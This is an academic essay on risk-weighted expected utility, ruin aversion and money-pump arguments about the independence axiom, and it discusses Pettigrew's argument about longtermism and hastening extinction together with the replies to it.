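Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks these equally likely. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, yet it seems reasonable for her to prefer the first. Concave utility can't explain this preference, because the hundredth species would please her as much as the first.

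To apply Buchak's formula, we list the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. The agent is sure of getting at least the worst, so we start there. We then add each step up to a better outcome, weighted by the transformed chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as the second worst, and so on. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, r(p) is below p for every p between 0 and 1, and the agent is risk-averse.

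Buchak's example of a reasonable risk function is r(p) = p². With it, Sheila values the second reserve at only 0.25 × 100 = 25 species. Since p² is the chance that two independent draws both succeed, an agent with this function values a lottery at the average utility of the worse of two draws, while an expected utility maximizer uses the average utility of a single draw.

The risk function applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, because applying it to each outcome's probability separately can make an agent prefer a worse option. If she squared each probability, for example, an even chance of $100 or $101 would score 50.25, and she would prefer a certain $99. Under Buchak's formula, the gamble scores 100.25.

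Buchak's motive is that people care about what she calls global properties of gambles, such as the minimum, and expected utility does not account for this. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) describes the resulting preferences as intuitively appealing and apparently consistent. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* illustrates the contrast by explaining that, under expected utility, a 50% chance of a million dollars adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else the gamble contains. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is rational and denies only that rationality requires it.

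The economist John Quiggin had already published the formula in 1982. Economists call such theories rank-dependent utility and mostly use them to describe how people actually choose. Buchak defends the formula as an account of how people may rationally choose.

### Small bets and curvature

An expected-utility maximizer can express attitudes to risk only through the curvature of her utility function. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this restriction has absurd implications for people who refuse modest bets.

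Suppose a woman refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. The next $110 must add no more to her utility than the last $100 did. Since her utility is concave, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of each further $210, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least 1/11 every $210. Even an infinite gain is therefore worth no more to her than $2,310 (11 × $210) would be if every dollar were worth what one is at her present wealth. Below her present wealth, the value of a dollar rises at least as fast, so losing $1,700 would lower her utility by more than any gain could raise it. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,700 or gaining any sum at all.

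Rabin also recounts an example that Hansson published in 1988. A person with exponential utility who is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21 or nothing must prefer the $7 to a 38% chance of any prize, however large.

A risk function can explain the refusal without this consequence. Suppose the woman values money linearly and r(1/2) = 0.45. She refuses the small bet because 0.45 × 210 is less than 100, but she would accept a bet with equal chances of losing $1,700 and gaining $2,100. This is a reason not to explain every attitude to risk by the utility function.

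It is a weaker reason to adopt Buchak's theory. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter 2006) reports Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem arises only if utility depends on total wealth instead of income. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general. The woman's risk function explains her refusal only if she considers the bet apart from her other risks. Suppose her income this year is equally likely to fall anywhere in a $10,000 range. If r(p) = p^1.15, which makes r(1/2) about 0.45, adding the bet to this income raises her score by more than $4, close to the bet's expected gain of $5, so she accepts it.

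### A test for a risk function

If a risk-weighted agent refuses a chance of ruin, an observer may mistake her for an expected utility maximizer who thinks ruin is worse than she does. For example, say her utilities are 0 for ruin, 0.9 for the status quo and 1 for a better state, and her risk function is p². A gamble with a 94% chance of the better state and a 6% chance of ruin has a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.94², or about 0.884. This is less than 0.9, so she refuses. She would accept only if the chance of the better state were above √0.9, or about 94.9%.

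An ordinary agent whose status quo has utility 0.949 refuses at the same threshold. To distinguish the two agents, we can have each choose an option before we toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gets the better state whatever she chose, and if it lands tails, she gets the option she chose.

| Option | Risk-weighted agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.9 | 0.949 |
| Gamble | 0.884: refuse | 0.94: refuse |
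| Heads: better state; tails: status quo | 0.925 | 0.974 |
| Heads: better state; tails: gamble | 0.941: accept | 0.97: refuse |

The gamble now leads to the better state with probability 97%, so it scores 0.97² = 0.941, while the safer option scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.925. She switches to the gamble because the worse of two draws from it is usually the better state, while the worse of two draws from the safer option is usually the status quo. She accepts the gamble by itself only if its chance of ruin is below 5.1%, but with the coin toss added she accepts up to 7.6%.

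No utility function can reproduce both choices. On a scale from 0 for ruin to 1 for the better state, her refusal requires the status quo to have a utility above 0.94. Her acceptance requires 0.5 + 0.5 × u(status quo) to be less than 0.97, which puts the same utility below 0.94. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity but violate independence. Pettigrew has argued that expected utility can capture such preferences if we describe the outcomes more finely, but Buchak rejects his argument.

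However, the test doesn't work with every common part. If heads leads to ruin instead of the better state, both options score a quarter of what they score without the coin, and she still refuses the gamble. When a lottery offers a prize of utility y with probability p, and otherwise ruin at 0, her score is p²y, the square of p√y. She therefore ranks all such lotteries the same way as an ordinary agent whose utility is the square root of hers. In Cowen's game of double or nothing with the Earth, both agents would require a 70.7% chance of doubling. We couldn't tell from any series of one-off bets of this form whether an agent's caution came from her utilities or her risk function.

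The patient from the first section was indifferent to a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin in good health, but gladly accepted the same risk when she already had an even chance of dying. The risk function p² doesn't fit her choices, because it would make her indifferent both times. Suppose instead that her risk function is (p + p²)/2, the average of the ordinary agent's weight and that of the agent who imagines two draws. If the better state has utility 1, her indifference in good health puts the utility of the status quo at 0.9985. When she is ill, the status quo has a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.37444 and the risky option 0.37450, so she takes the risk. Buchak's theory can therefore represent her choices, which expected utility theory cannot do with any utility function on the three outcomes.

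### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew argues that someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may have to hasten extinction rather than work harder to prevent it. He is responding to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future for humanity. Longtermists usually argue that small reductions in the risk of extinction have enormous expected value.

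Pettigrew considers four possible futures and values them by total human happiness, with one unit for each year of extremely happy life. In the best, ten billion people live wonderful lives for a billion years, and in the worst, the same number live in constant misery for as long. A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that raises it by the same amount through peaceful and painless means. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. With Pettigrew's risk function, p^1.5, Sheila would prefer 36 species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. The table shows how much each future contributes to the value of doing nothing.

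| Future | Utility | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 0.32 trillion |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | 0.1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

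For an expected-utility maximizer, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1, and giving to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units. For the risk-weighted donor, the miserable future outweighs everything else. Giving to the Happy Future Fund lowers her risk-weighted expected utility by about 9 million units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much, so she should give to the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew reached the same conclusion in his earlier *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), with different probabilities and a different middling future.

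The same conclusion followed from a concave utility function in the comparison of utility functions above, but here the donor's utility is linear in happiness. Her risk function raises the weight of the miserable future by only half but reduces the weight of the happy future by a factor of 316, which accounts for most of the effect. Pettigrew finds that the conclusion holds for any probability of extinction. It is more sensitive to other assumptions: at an exponent of 1.5, tripling the value of the happy future reverses it, and if the miserable future had a probability of one in a billion, no exponent below 200 would support it.

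The shape of the risk function matters even more. A donor with the patient's function, (p + p²)/2, gives the miserable future the same extra weight as Pettigrew's donor. In Sheila's place, she would value the even chance of 100 species at 37.5, against 35.4 with Pettigrew's p^1.5, so the two are almost equally cautious about birds. But she halves the weight of the happy future instead of dividing it by 316. That future then adds 50 trillion to her score, so she gives to the Happy Future Fund. We can learn very little from choices at ordinary odds about how someone should weigh a 1 in 100,000 chance of paradise, and Pettigrew's conclusion depends on that weight.

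Pettigrew does not endorse the conclusion outright. He expects many readers to see it as a refutation of the longtermists' theory of value or of their consequentialist ethics, and he takes no position on which response is right.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

Pettigrew argues that even a risk-neutral donor should probably choose as a risk-averse one would, because most people are risk-averse. The argument rests on an example in which eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain. Their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on and risk a fall that would badly injure them all. Five would go on and three would turn back, though they don't differ in how much they value the summit or fear injury. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Buchak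 had proposed a stricter principle for decisions on behalf of a single person. If we don't know the person's attitude to risk, we should use the most cautious one that is reasonable.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should defer to other people's risk functions at all. If a risk function is only a person's judgment about how to pursue her goals, it gives us little reason to imitate her when we act in her interests. If it does reflect her interests, the problem is that Buchak's theory permits her to hold two preferences together. She may prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 1% chance of a large benefit, a 1% chance of nothing and a 98% chance of the small benefit. She may also prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. She will have both preferences if her risk function is p² and the large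 benefit is between 4 and 200 times the small one.

Suppose two people have these preferences, and a policy gives one of them the small benefit for certain and the other a 1% chance of the large one. Both prefer this policy to an alternative that gives each the lottery he or she likes less. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that we can match the outcomes so that, whatever happens, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial planner should then be indifferent between the policies, although everyone affected prefers the first.

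They also offer another explanation of the hikers case, which is that the leader may have a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's risk function. It also explains why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash.

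A further difficulty is that our choices affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. A cautious attitude favours the certain life and a risk-loving one favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, deferring to that child's attitude implies that she should have had the other.

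Judging each option by the attitudes to risk of the people it would create avoids this result but leads to another. Suppose a couple's child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the family lives, but would grow up bold in the city and cautious in the suburbs. A bold child would value this gamble more highly, so on this view the couple should move to the city even if both the happy life and the unhappy life would be slightly worse there.

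Pettigrew anticipated some of this. He proposed choosing cautiously at least when every population we might create would be cautious on the whole. He adds that even if people in the long happy future evolved to love risk, they would be the lucky ones, and the people who suffer harm should count for more. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it unlikely that every possible population would be cautious, and they expect the puzzles to return even if all were cautious, but to different degrees.

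Andreas Mogensen traces the trouble to the order in which we combine people and possibilities. We can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply one risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or we can evaluate each person's prospects with their own risk function and then combine the results. An example from Pettigrew shows how these methods differ. Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse, with the risk function p^1.4. Option A gives Ann an even chance of +12 or −8 and gives Bob nothing. Option B gives Bob that gamble and gives Ann a certain 1. Ann prefers A because her expected value is 2 under A and 1 under B. Bob also prefers A because he values the gamble at −0.42. But B has the higher total in either outcome, at 13 or −7 against 12 or −8, so anyone who adds up welfare first must choose B.

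Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk supports evaluating each person's prospects before combining them, since adding welfare first can go against what everyone concerned prefers. But evaluating prospects first conflicts with consequentialism, because it can favor an option whose outcome is worse whatever happens. It also may not work when our choices determine who exists, because someone who exists in only one possible future has no welfare in the others to include in the calculation. Adding welfare first still works in that case, but we can't justify it as respect for anyone's attitudes. If Mogensen is right, the risk-neutral donor has no reason of this kind to hasten extinction, but a donor who is risk-averse herself still faces the original argument.

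Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that argument too. A donor who fears a long miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her risk function, she does better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to happy or middling futures than to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully, given how many people want children. Realistic methods, such as war or runaway climate change, would probably make a miserable future more likely. This is a strong practical objection, but they concede that it doesn't settle whether extinction now would be better if the only alternative were extinction later.

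### Why risk weighting is not ruin aversion

In the gamble with a 94% chance of the better state, ruin was the worst outcome, so a risk-averse function raised its weight. In Pettigrew's example, extinction ranks above long misery, and the same function makes extinction attractive as a way to avoid that misery. The weight Buchak's agent gives an outcome depends on its rank, whether or not the outcome ends all further choices. If Pettigrew's donor wants to prevent extinction, she can give it a lower utility. With the risk function p^1.5, that utility would have to be below about −6 × 10^11, as bad as 60 years of unremitting misery for ten billion people. She would then be relying on a judgment about how bad extinction is, as an expected-utility maximizer does.

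Even when ruin is the worst possible outcome, risk weighting provides little protection against small chances of it. With the risk function p², a one in a billion chance of dying rather than keeping the status quo counts almost exactly as two in a billion. This hardly helps explain why people refused €152,450 to take a pill with that risk. A large enough prize can also still justify a high risk of ruin. If utility is linear and ruin has utility 0, an agent who uses p² will stake the world on the same long shots as an expected utility maximizer with square-root utility.

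Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a case in which the agent's wish to avoid risk even conflicts with a wish to prevent terrible futures. There is a 30% chance that the civilizations on our planet and a nearby one will both become dystopias. Otherwise, both will become utopias. A dystopia is worth −100, a utopia 100 and an empty planet 0. With the function p², this gamble is worth −2 for a single planet, so the agent would rather end civilization here. She can do it now, or wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting her end civilization on the other planet too.

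If she acts now, her score is −2, from the gamble on the other planet. If she waits, the chance of ending with a utopia there falls from 70% to 35%, the chance of a dystopia falls from 30% to 15%, and both planets are empty with a probability of 50%. This scores

−100 × (1 − 0.85²) + 100 × 0.35² = −15.5

She therefore refuses to wait, although waiting could only give her a chance to prevent a gamble she thinks is not worth taking. Someone whose main aim was to prevent terrible suffering would wait.

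### Risk weighting over many decisions

Johanna Thoma has argued that Buchak's theory makes little difference in practice, because people face a long series of risky decisions. If an agent chooses the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it, a policy called resolute choice, good and bad luck largely cancel out. The agent's total is then almost certain to be close to its expected value, so a risk function has little effect.

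Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, compares two ways to donate $50. One certainly cures one person of blindness, and the other has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. With the risk function p² and utility equal to the number cured, the gamble has a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.0101 and the certain cure has 1. Wilkinson proves that for any continuous risk function, an agent who repeats a choice often enough will prefer the option with the higher expected value. The same holds for an expected-utility maximizer, except with certain utility functions, such as the exponential, for which repetition never changes the agent's preference.

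The number of repetitions can be very large. With square-root utility, Wilkinson calculates, an ordinary agent prefers the gambles after about 2,540 repetitions. For the agent who uses p², Wilkinson gives a figure of only 11, but this is a mistake. Eleven gambles score about 1.1, which beats one cure but not the eleven cures she could have had. The score of n gambles is roughly

1.01n − 5.67√n

The penalty for risk grows with the square root of n, while the advantage in expected value grows in proportion to n, but by only 0.01 per donation. She therefore prefers the gambles only once there are about 320,000 donations, or ten a day for almost 90 years. If the gamble could cure 150 people instead of 101, fewer than 300 donations would be enough. The long-run argument is strong when the risky option is much better on average, but has almost no force when it is only slightly better.

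Wilkinson lists other exceptions. If two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse agent prefers the safer one however often she repeats the choice. If the stakes in one decision are high enough compared with those in the rest of her life, the other decisions do not average the risk away. An agent who rejects resolute choice and treats each decision separately can also remain cautious near the end of her life, when few decisions are left. Thoma thinks a theory that differs from its rival only in rare, high-stakes cases is not a real alternative. Wilkinson replies that choosing correctly matters most in these cases, such as when a political leader is deciding whether to start a war.

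Ruin is a more basic exception, because it ends the series. Wilkinson's theorems assume that later gains and losses arrive whatever happens in the present decision, but someone who is ruined does not receive them. Suppose an agent with the risk function p² has so many small bets ahead of her that their total value, V, is nearly certain. She is offered a gamble with a 94% chance of adding G to this total and a 6% chance of ruin, which would leave her with nothing. A risk-neutral agent accepts if 0.94 × (V + G) exceeds V, so G must be more than about 6.4% of V. The risk-weighted agent accepts if 0.94² × (V + G) exceeds V, so G must be more than about 13.2% of V. The gap between these percentages stays the same however many decisions lie ahead, because each future decision also adds to what she would lose.

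## Consistency over time and the pressure to obey the axioms

Defenders of expected utility claim only that every *coherent* way of avoiding ruin reduces to a utility function. Caps on the chance of ruin, Buchak's risk functions and absolute priority for survival do not reduce to one, so the defenders must call agents who follow these rules incoherent. If "incoherent" just means that an agent violates an axiom, this is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to change. The defenders need a fault that someone who doubts the axioms would also recognize. Their best candidate is inconsistency over time, where an agent's later choices undo her earlier plans.

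### Hammond's argument for independence

The economist Peter Hammond published the central result in his 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. He represents a decision problem as a tree. Some branching points are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in a consequence. A decision rule specifies which options are acceptable at each choice in every finite tree.

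*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay by Ihor Kendiukhov, sums up Hammond's premises as two requirements. An agent must follow through on her plans, making each later choice as she intended at the start. She must also judge each choice only by what is still possible from that point on. Decision theorists call this second requirement consequentialism, though it is not the ethical theory of that name.

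Together they imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and a coin toss will give her C on tails and a choice between A and B on heads. If the coin lands heads, C is no longer possible, so she compares only A and B, and takes A. Because she follows through on her plans, she must have planned before the toss to take A. She therefore prefers a toss between A and C to a toss between B and C. The same reasoning works for any C and any probability in place of one half.

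Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries from the agent's behavior across all possible trees, rather than assuming that she has one. The derivation depends on a strong requirement, that her decision rule cover every tree and always name at least one acceptable option. A cap on ruin names no acceptable option when every option exceeds it, as might happen for a patient whose treatments are all dangerous, so a capped agent needs a further rule for such cases.

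### Two expeditions under one cap

Suppose an explorer caps her lifetime chance of dying on an expedition at 1%. Within that limit she maximizes her expected earnings, counting death as earning nothing. She can join a spring expedition that pays $300,000 and an autumn expedition that pays $100,000, and each has a 0.8% chance of killing her.

| Plan | Chance of death | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
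| Stay at home | 0% | $0 |
| Autumn only | 0.8% | $99,200 |
| Spring only | 0.8% | $297,600 |
| Both | 1.59% | $393,600 |

The best plan within the cap is to go in the spring and stay at home in the autumn. She goes, survives and comes back with $300,000. If she now applies the 1% cap only to future risks, the autumn expedition is within it and raises her expected total from $300,000 to $396,800. So she goes again, and her two choices together carry a 1.59% chance of death. If similar offers kept coming, she would accept every one. Her chance of dying on one of the first 20 expeditions would be 14.8%, even though each choice would be within the cap when she made it.

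In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) makes this complaint about the main alternatives to expected utility in general. People who follow them risk revising their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the meantime". The explorer knew in the spring that she might survive, and surviving taught her nothing about the autumn.

An agent with a fixed penalty for death avoids this. Suppose she subtracts K times the chance of death from her expected earnings. Before the spring, she prefers both expeditions to the spring one alone if K is below $12.1 million. Once she is home with $300,000, she compares that sum with $396,800 − 0.008K, and again prefers to go if K is below $12.1 million. She does consider the $300,000 she could lose, but the risk of the spring expedition only multiplies the difference between the two plans by 0.992, which cannot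 reverse her preference.

### A money pump

An exploiter who knows the explorer's preferences can profit from her change of mind. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to argue that rational agents obey the axioms. In a money-pump argument, an otherwise rational agent who violates some requirement ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. The foreknowledge matters, because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than they do. Applied to the explorer, Gustafsson's pump for independence works as follows:

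1. She has signed up for the spring expedition. The organizer of the autumn expedition tells her that he will offer her a place when she returns, unless she pays him $50,000 now to leave her alone.
2. She works out what she would do in the autumn. Applying the cap afresh, she would accept.
3. If she refuses to pay, she will therefore go on both expeditions, and her chance of death will be 1.59%, which is above her cap.
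4. If she pays, she will go only in the spring. Her chance of death will be 0.8%, and her expected earnings after the fee will be $247,600. She pays.

She could have kept the $50,000, gone in the spring and turned down the autumn offer. That would have left her $50,000 better off whether or not she survived the spring. Gustafsson accepts that an agent in her position chooses sensibly when she pays, given her preferences, and concludes that the preferences are at fault.

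The pump also works on the risk-weighted agent who refused a 6% chance of ruin by itself but accepted it when a coin toss might give her the better state anyway. Before the toss, she plans to take the gamble if the coin lands tails, but she knows that if it does, she will prefer the status quo. The plan with the gamble scored 0.941 and the plan with the status quo 0.925, so she would pay a fee worth 0.01 in every outcome to stop herself from choosing the status quo.

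The argument assumes that the agent predicts her later choices and reasons backward from them, and that if she prefers one thing to another, she is willing to pay at least a little for it. Gustafsson also assumes what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether an option is rational does not depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. This premise is close to Hammond's consequentialism, and it is the one that defenders of caps or risk functions have most reason to reject.

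### Resolute and sophisticated choice

One escape is resolute choice, which means picking the best plan at the start and sticking to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen set it out in 1990. The resolute explorer goes in the spring, refuses to pay the organizer, and stays at home in the autumn. She earns the full $297,600 in expectation and stays within her cap.

The drawback is that she no longer judges each choice only by what lies ahead. Suppose her sister has the same cap, has never been on an expedition and has just inherited $300,000. In the autumn the sisters have the same money and the same offer, but the sister accepts and the explorer declines. The explorer has only about 0.2 percentage points of her allowance left, so for the rest of her life she must refuse any expedition more dangerous than that, whatever it pays. Her choice also depends on when she adopted the cap. If she had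 adopted it in the summer, she would have gone in the autumn.

*Sophisticated choice*, which goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, keeps the forward-looking standard and gives up the best plan. The sophisticated explorer predicts what she will do later and plans around it. Since going in the spring would lead her to go in the autumn as well, she joins only the autumn expedition. She runs the same 0.8% risk as the resolute explorer for a third of the money. This lowers her expected earnings by $198,400, and she would pay up to that amount for a way to bind herself to the best plan.

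Kendiukhov originally wrote in his essay that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps because they never abandon a plan. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that such an agent can still pay for something she could have had for free, as the explorer does when she pays the organizer. Kendiukhov added a note accepting the point, and he now thinks only resolute choice avoids money pumps.

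### Whether a resolute agent acts against her own preferences

Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. Thornley condenses the main objection into a dilemma. In the autumn, the resolute explorer may still prefer to go but stay at home only because she planned to. She then acts against her preference at the moment of choice, which looks irrational. Or adopting the plan may have changed her preference, so she now wants to stay at home. In that case she escapes the pump by abandoning the preferences that the theory was supposed to defend.

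Two of the other versions try to avoid the dilemma. In one, an agent who adopts a plan loses the ability to depart from it. Gustafsson answers that people can usually break their plans, and that binding oneself, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast, is an extra option that the original problem did not include. An exploiter could charge for it.

On the other version, she cares about keeping to her plan, so staying at home as planned is a different outcome from merely staying at home. Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives her no reason to act once the reasons behind it have lapsed. Preferring to stay at home because she could once have kept some money would mean caring about sunk costs. Gustafsson's reply restricts how finely outcomes can be divided, much as Broome did, and Gustafsson needs the restriction for the same reason.

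*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes a milder position. It grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because the rationality of actions is a local matter. It also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

Kendiukhov argues that people who maximize long-run growth are natural resolute choosers. They assess their whole sequence of bets at once, then carry out the strategy that makes wealth grow fastest. He answers the dilemma by saying that at every point they prefer to carry out the strategy that is best for the whole trajectory, so they neither act against their preferences nor revise them. On his view, the dilemma works only if an agent's real preferences at each choice must concern what is still possible, and rejecting independence means rejecting that assumption.

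A commenter on the essay pointed out that expected-utility maximizers also stick to their original plans, so sticking to a plan does not set growth-maximizers apart as resolute. To show that they are resolute, Kendiukhov would need a case in which they keep to a plan they would not choose if they started afresh. The bet that wins 60% of the time is not such a case, because the best stake is 20% of wealth whether the gambler calculates it at the start or after 50 rounds. An agent with logarithmic utility stakes the same 20% without being resolute. It is also doubtful that the growth rule violates independence.

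His reply works better as a defense of the cap. The explorer can say that she only ever cared about her total chance of dying over a lifetime of expeditions, not the risk of each one. In the autumn she prefers to stay at home because going would bring her total risk to 1.59%. She had the same preference in the spring, so she has neither changed her wishes nor acted against them. Her critics can still object to her counting a danger that is over, but they would be objecting to what she cares about, and the dilemma doesn't strengthen that objection.

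### Garrabrant's case against the axioms

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives a general reason for letting events that did not happen affect a choice. In a 2022 comment that Kendiukhov quotes, he wrote that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake." As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else, and he rejects this assumption. An *updateless* agent chooses a policy from a standpoint before the observation and follows it afterward, though the policy can prescribe different actions for different observations.

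In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob already does well in the worlds where he gets it, and this choice violates independence.

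We can reproduce the pattern by ranking plans by the product of Alice's and Bob's expected satisfaction, which gives the same order as the geometric mean that Garrabrant favors. Suppose Alice's satisfaction is 3 in Atlanta and 2 in Boston or California, while Bob's is 1 in Atlanta, 2 in Boston and 10 in California. Boston scores 2 × 2 = 4 and Atlanta scores 3 × 1 = 3. With an 80% chance of California, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback scores 2.2 × 8.2 = 18.04, and the plan with Boston as the fallback scores 2 × 8.4 = 16.8.

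Suppose the job falls through and someone offers to switch Alice and Bob from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. A couple who considered only the remaining options would pay. Alice and Bob refuse because they still regard Atlanta as the fair result of a policy that gave Bob a good chance of California.

Much of the example's appeal comes from fairness between two people. A defender of expected utility can say that moving to Atlanta after Bob has had his chance is a different outcome from moving there when he never had one. If it is rational to care about that difference, the couple may not violate independence. The explorer's case is harder to defend this way. She would be taking into account a possible world in which she died in the spring, and staying at home in the autumn does not benefit her in that world.

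A government that exposes its citizens to danger is closer to the couple. If it promised that a program of experiments would carry a total risk of at most 1%, it has a reason to keep the promise after the early experiments have gone well. But a utility function can include a broken promise as a bad outcome.

An updateless agent also need not violate independence. She can choose her policy before making any observations and still rank policies by expected utility. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, Kendiukhov's sequel to his essay, notes that the original formulation of updateless decision theory ranked policies this way, using expected utility as a placeholder. Garrabrant's observation therefore removes a premise from Hammond's argument, but the case against independence has to come from examples like the couple.

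### Why the case for continuity is weaker

Absolute priority for survival passes the tests that the cap fails. An explorer who follows it refuses both expeditions, in the spring and again in the autumn, so she has no plan to abandon. This holds in general because she ranks plans by their chance of survival and breaks ties by expected value. Both are averages, so a plan that is best at the start remains best at each later choice, and nobody can lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

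Hammond's argument does not count against this agent. His premises about plans and consequences yield completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity. He adds that separately, by requiring that a small change in the odds never makes an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable. His 1992 paper calls this axiom "minor but necessary", but it matters in debates about ruin because it is the only axiom she violates.

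Hammond later rebuilt the argument on the idea that a rational agent avoids consequences she could have predicted she would regret. Continuity is again an extra assumption, and Hammond confirmed in 2024 that both versions need it. His *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* even derives a lexicographic theory from his axioms, infinitesimal probabilities, a form of continuity and a further assumption.

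Gustafsson offers a separate argument, which he describes as almost a money pump. Suppose a survival-first agent will get the better state except for a one in a trillion chance of ruin. An exploiter offers to remove that chance for a fixed fee, small enough that she would still be better off than in the status quo. She pays, and she would pay the same fee if the chance were one in 10^100, so the exploiter collects the money and almost certainly never has to provide anything in return. Gustafsson proposes that a rational agent does not pay a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily unlikely to affect what she ends up with.

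He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one against sure losses, because the agent's payment removes a real chance of ruin. He also considers the reply that she thinks ruin infinitely worse than any loss of money. She should then pay any finite price to remove the tiniest risk. He finds this fanatical, but allows that an infinite difference may justify it. He says his argument is compelling for agents whose preferences contain no rationally permissible infinite differences. Someone who gives survival absolute priority claims to have such a difference, so the argument cannot show that she is irrational until we have settled whether rationality permits it.

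Gustafsson mentions a more extreme rule that illustrates the same gap. It compares lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome, then of the next worst, and so on. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and no exploiter can lead an agent who follows it to a sure loss.

An agent who gives ruin a utility of minus infinity is much easier to criticize, because when she cannot avoid some chance of ruin, she is indifferent between keeping $300,000 and burning it. Gustafsson's argument for the stronger form of independence relies on a dominance principle that rules out this indifference, and he notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger version of the principle.

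### Whether "coherent" has a neutral definition

We could call an agent coherent if she never knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free. This definition doesn't mention the axioms, and people on every side of the dispute can accept it. Expected-utility maximizers are coherent in this sense. So are the resolute explorer and the agent who puts survival first, though no utility function represents either of them. Under this definition, then, the reduction claim is false.

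A defender can add the premise that a coherent agent judges each choice only by what is still possible. This secures independence and excludes the resolute explorer, but she rejects the premise, and the survival-first agent still counts as coherent. To exclude the survival-first agent too, the defender must add continuity, or something like Gustafsson's ban on giving up a fixed amount for tiny reductions in risk. Each addition brings the reduction claim closer to true by excluding more people who avoid ruin in ways it does not cover.

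The sequel to Kendiukhov's essay similarly concludes that a way of scoring gambles is not coherent or incoherent on its own, but only as part of a package that includes how an agent's present plans constrain her later choices. The philosopher Brian Weatherson holds that a decision made in advance about what to do at some later point must agree with the decision made on reaching that point. He argues that this principle forces Buchak's risk function to be linear, although he admits that violating it leads to no money pump or sure loss. Kendiukhov replies that the two decisions concern different things, because the earlier one is about a whole gamble and the later one is about a fragment of it.

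When a person is deciding about her own life, Weatherson's side seems to have the stronger argument. The explorer would find it hard to explain why a danger she survived in the spring should make her turn down $100,000 in the autumn, when her sister, who faces exactly the same future, accepts it. But a critic who makes this argument is telling her which facts ought to matter to her. She can understand the argument and reject it without contradicting herself or losing any money to an exploiter.

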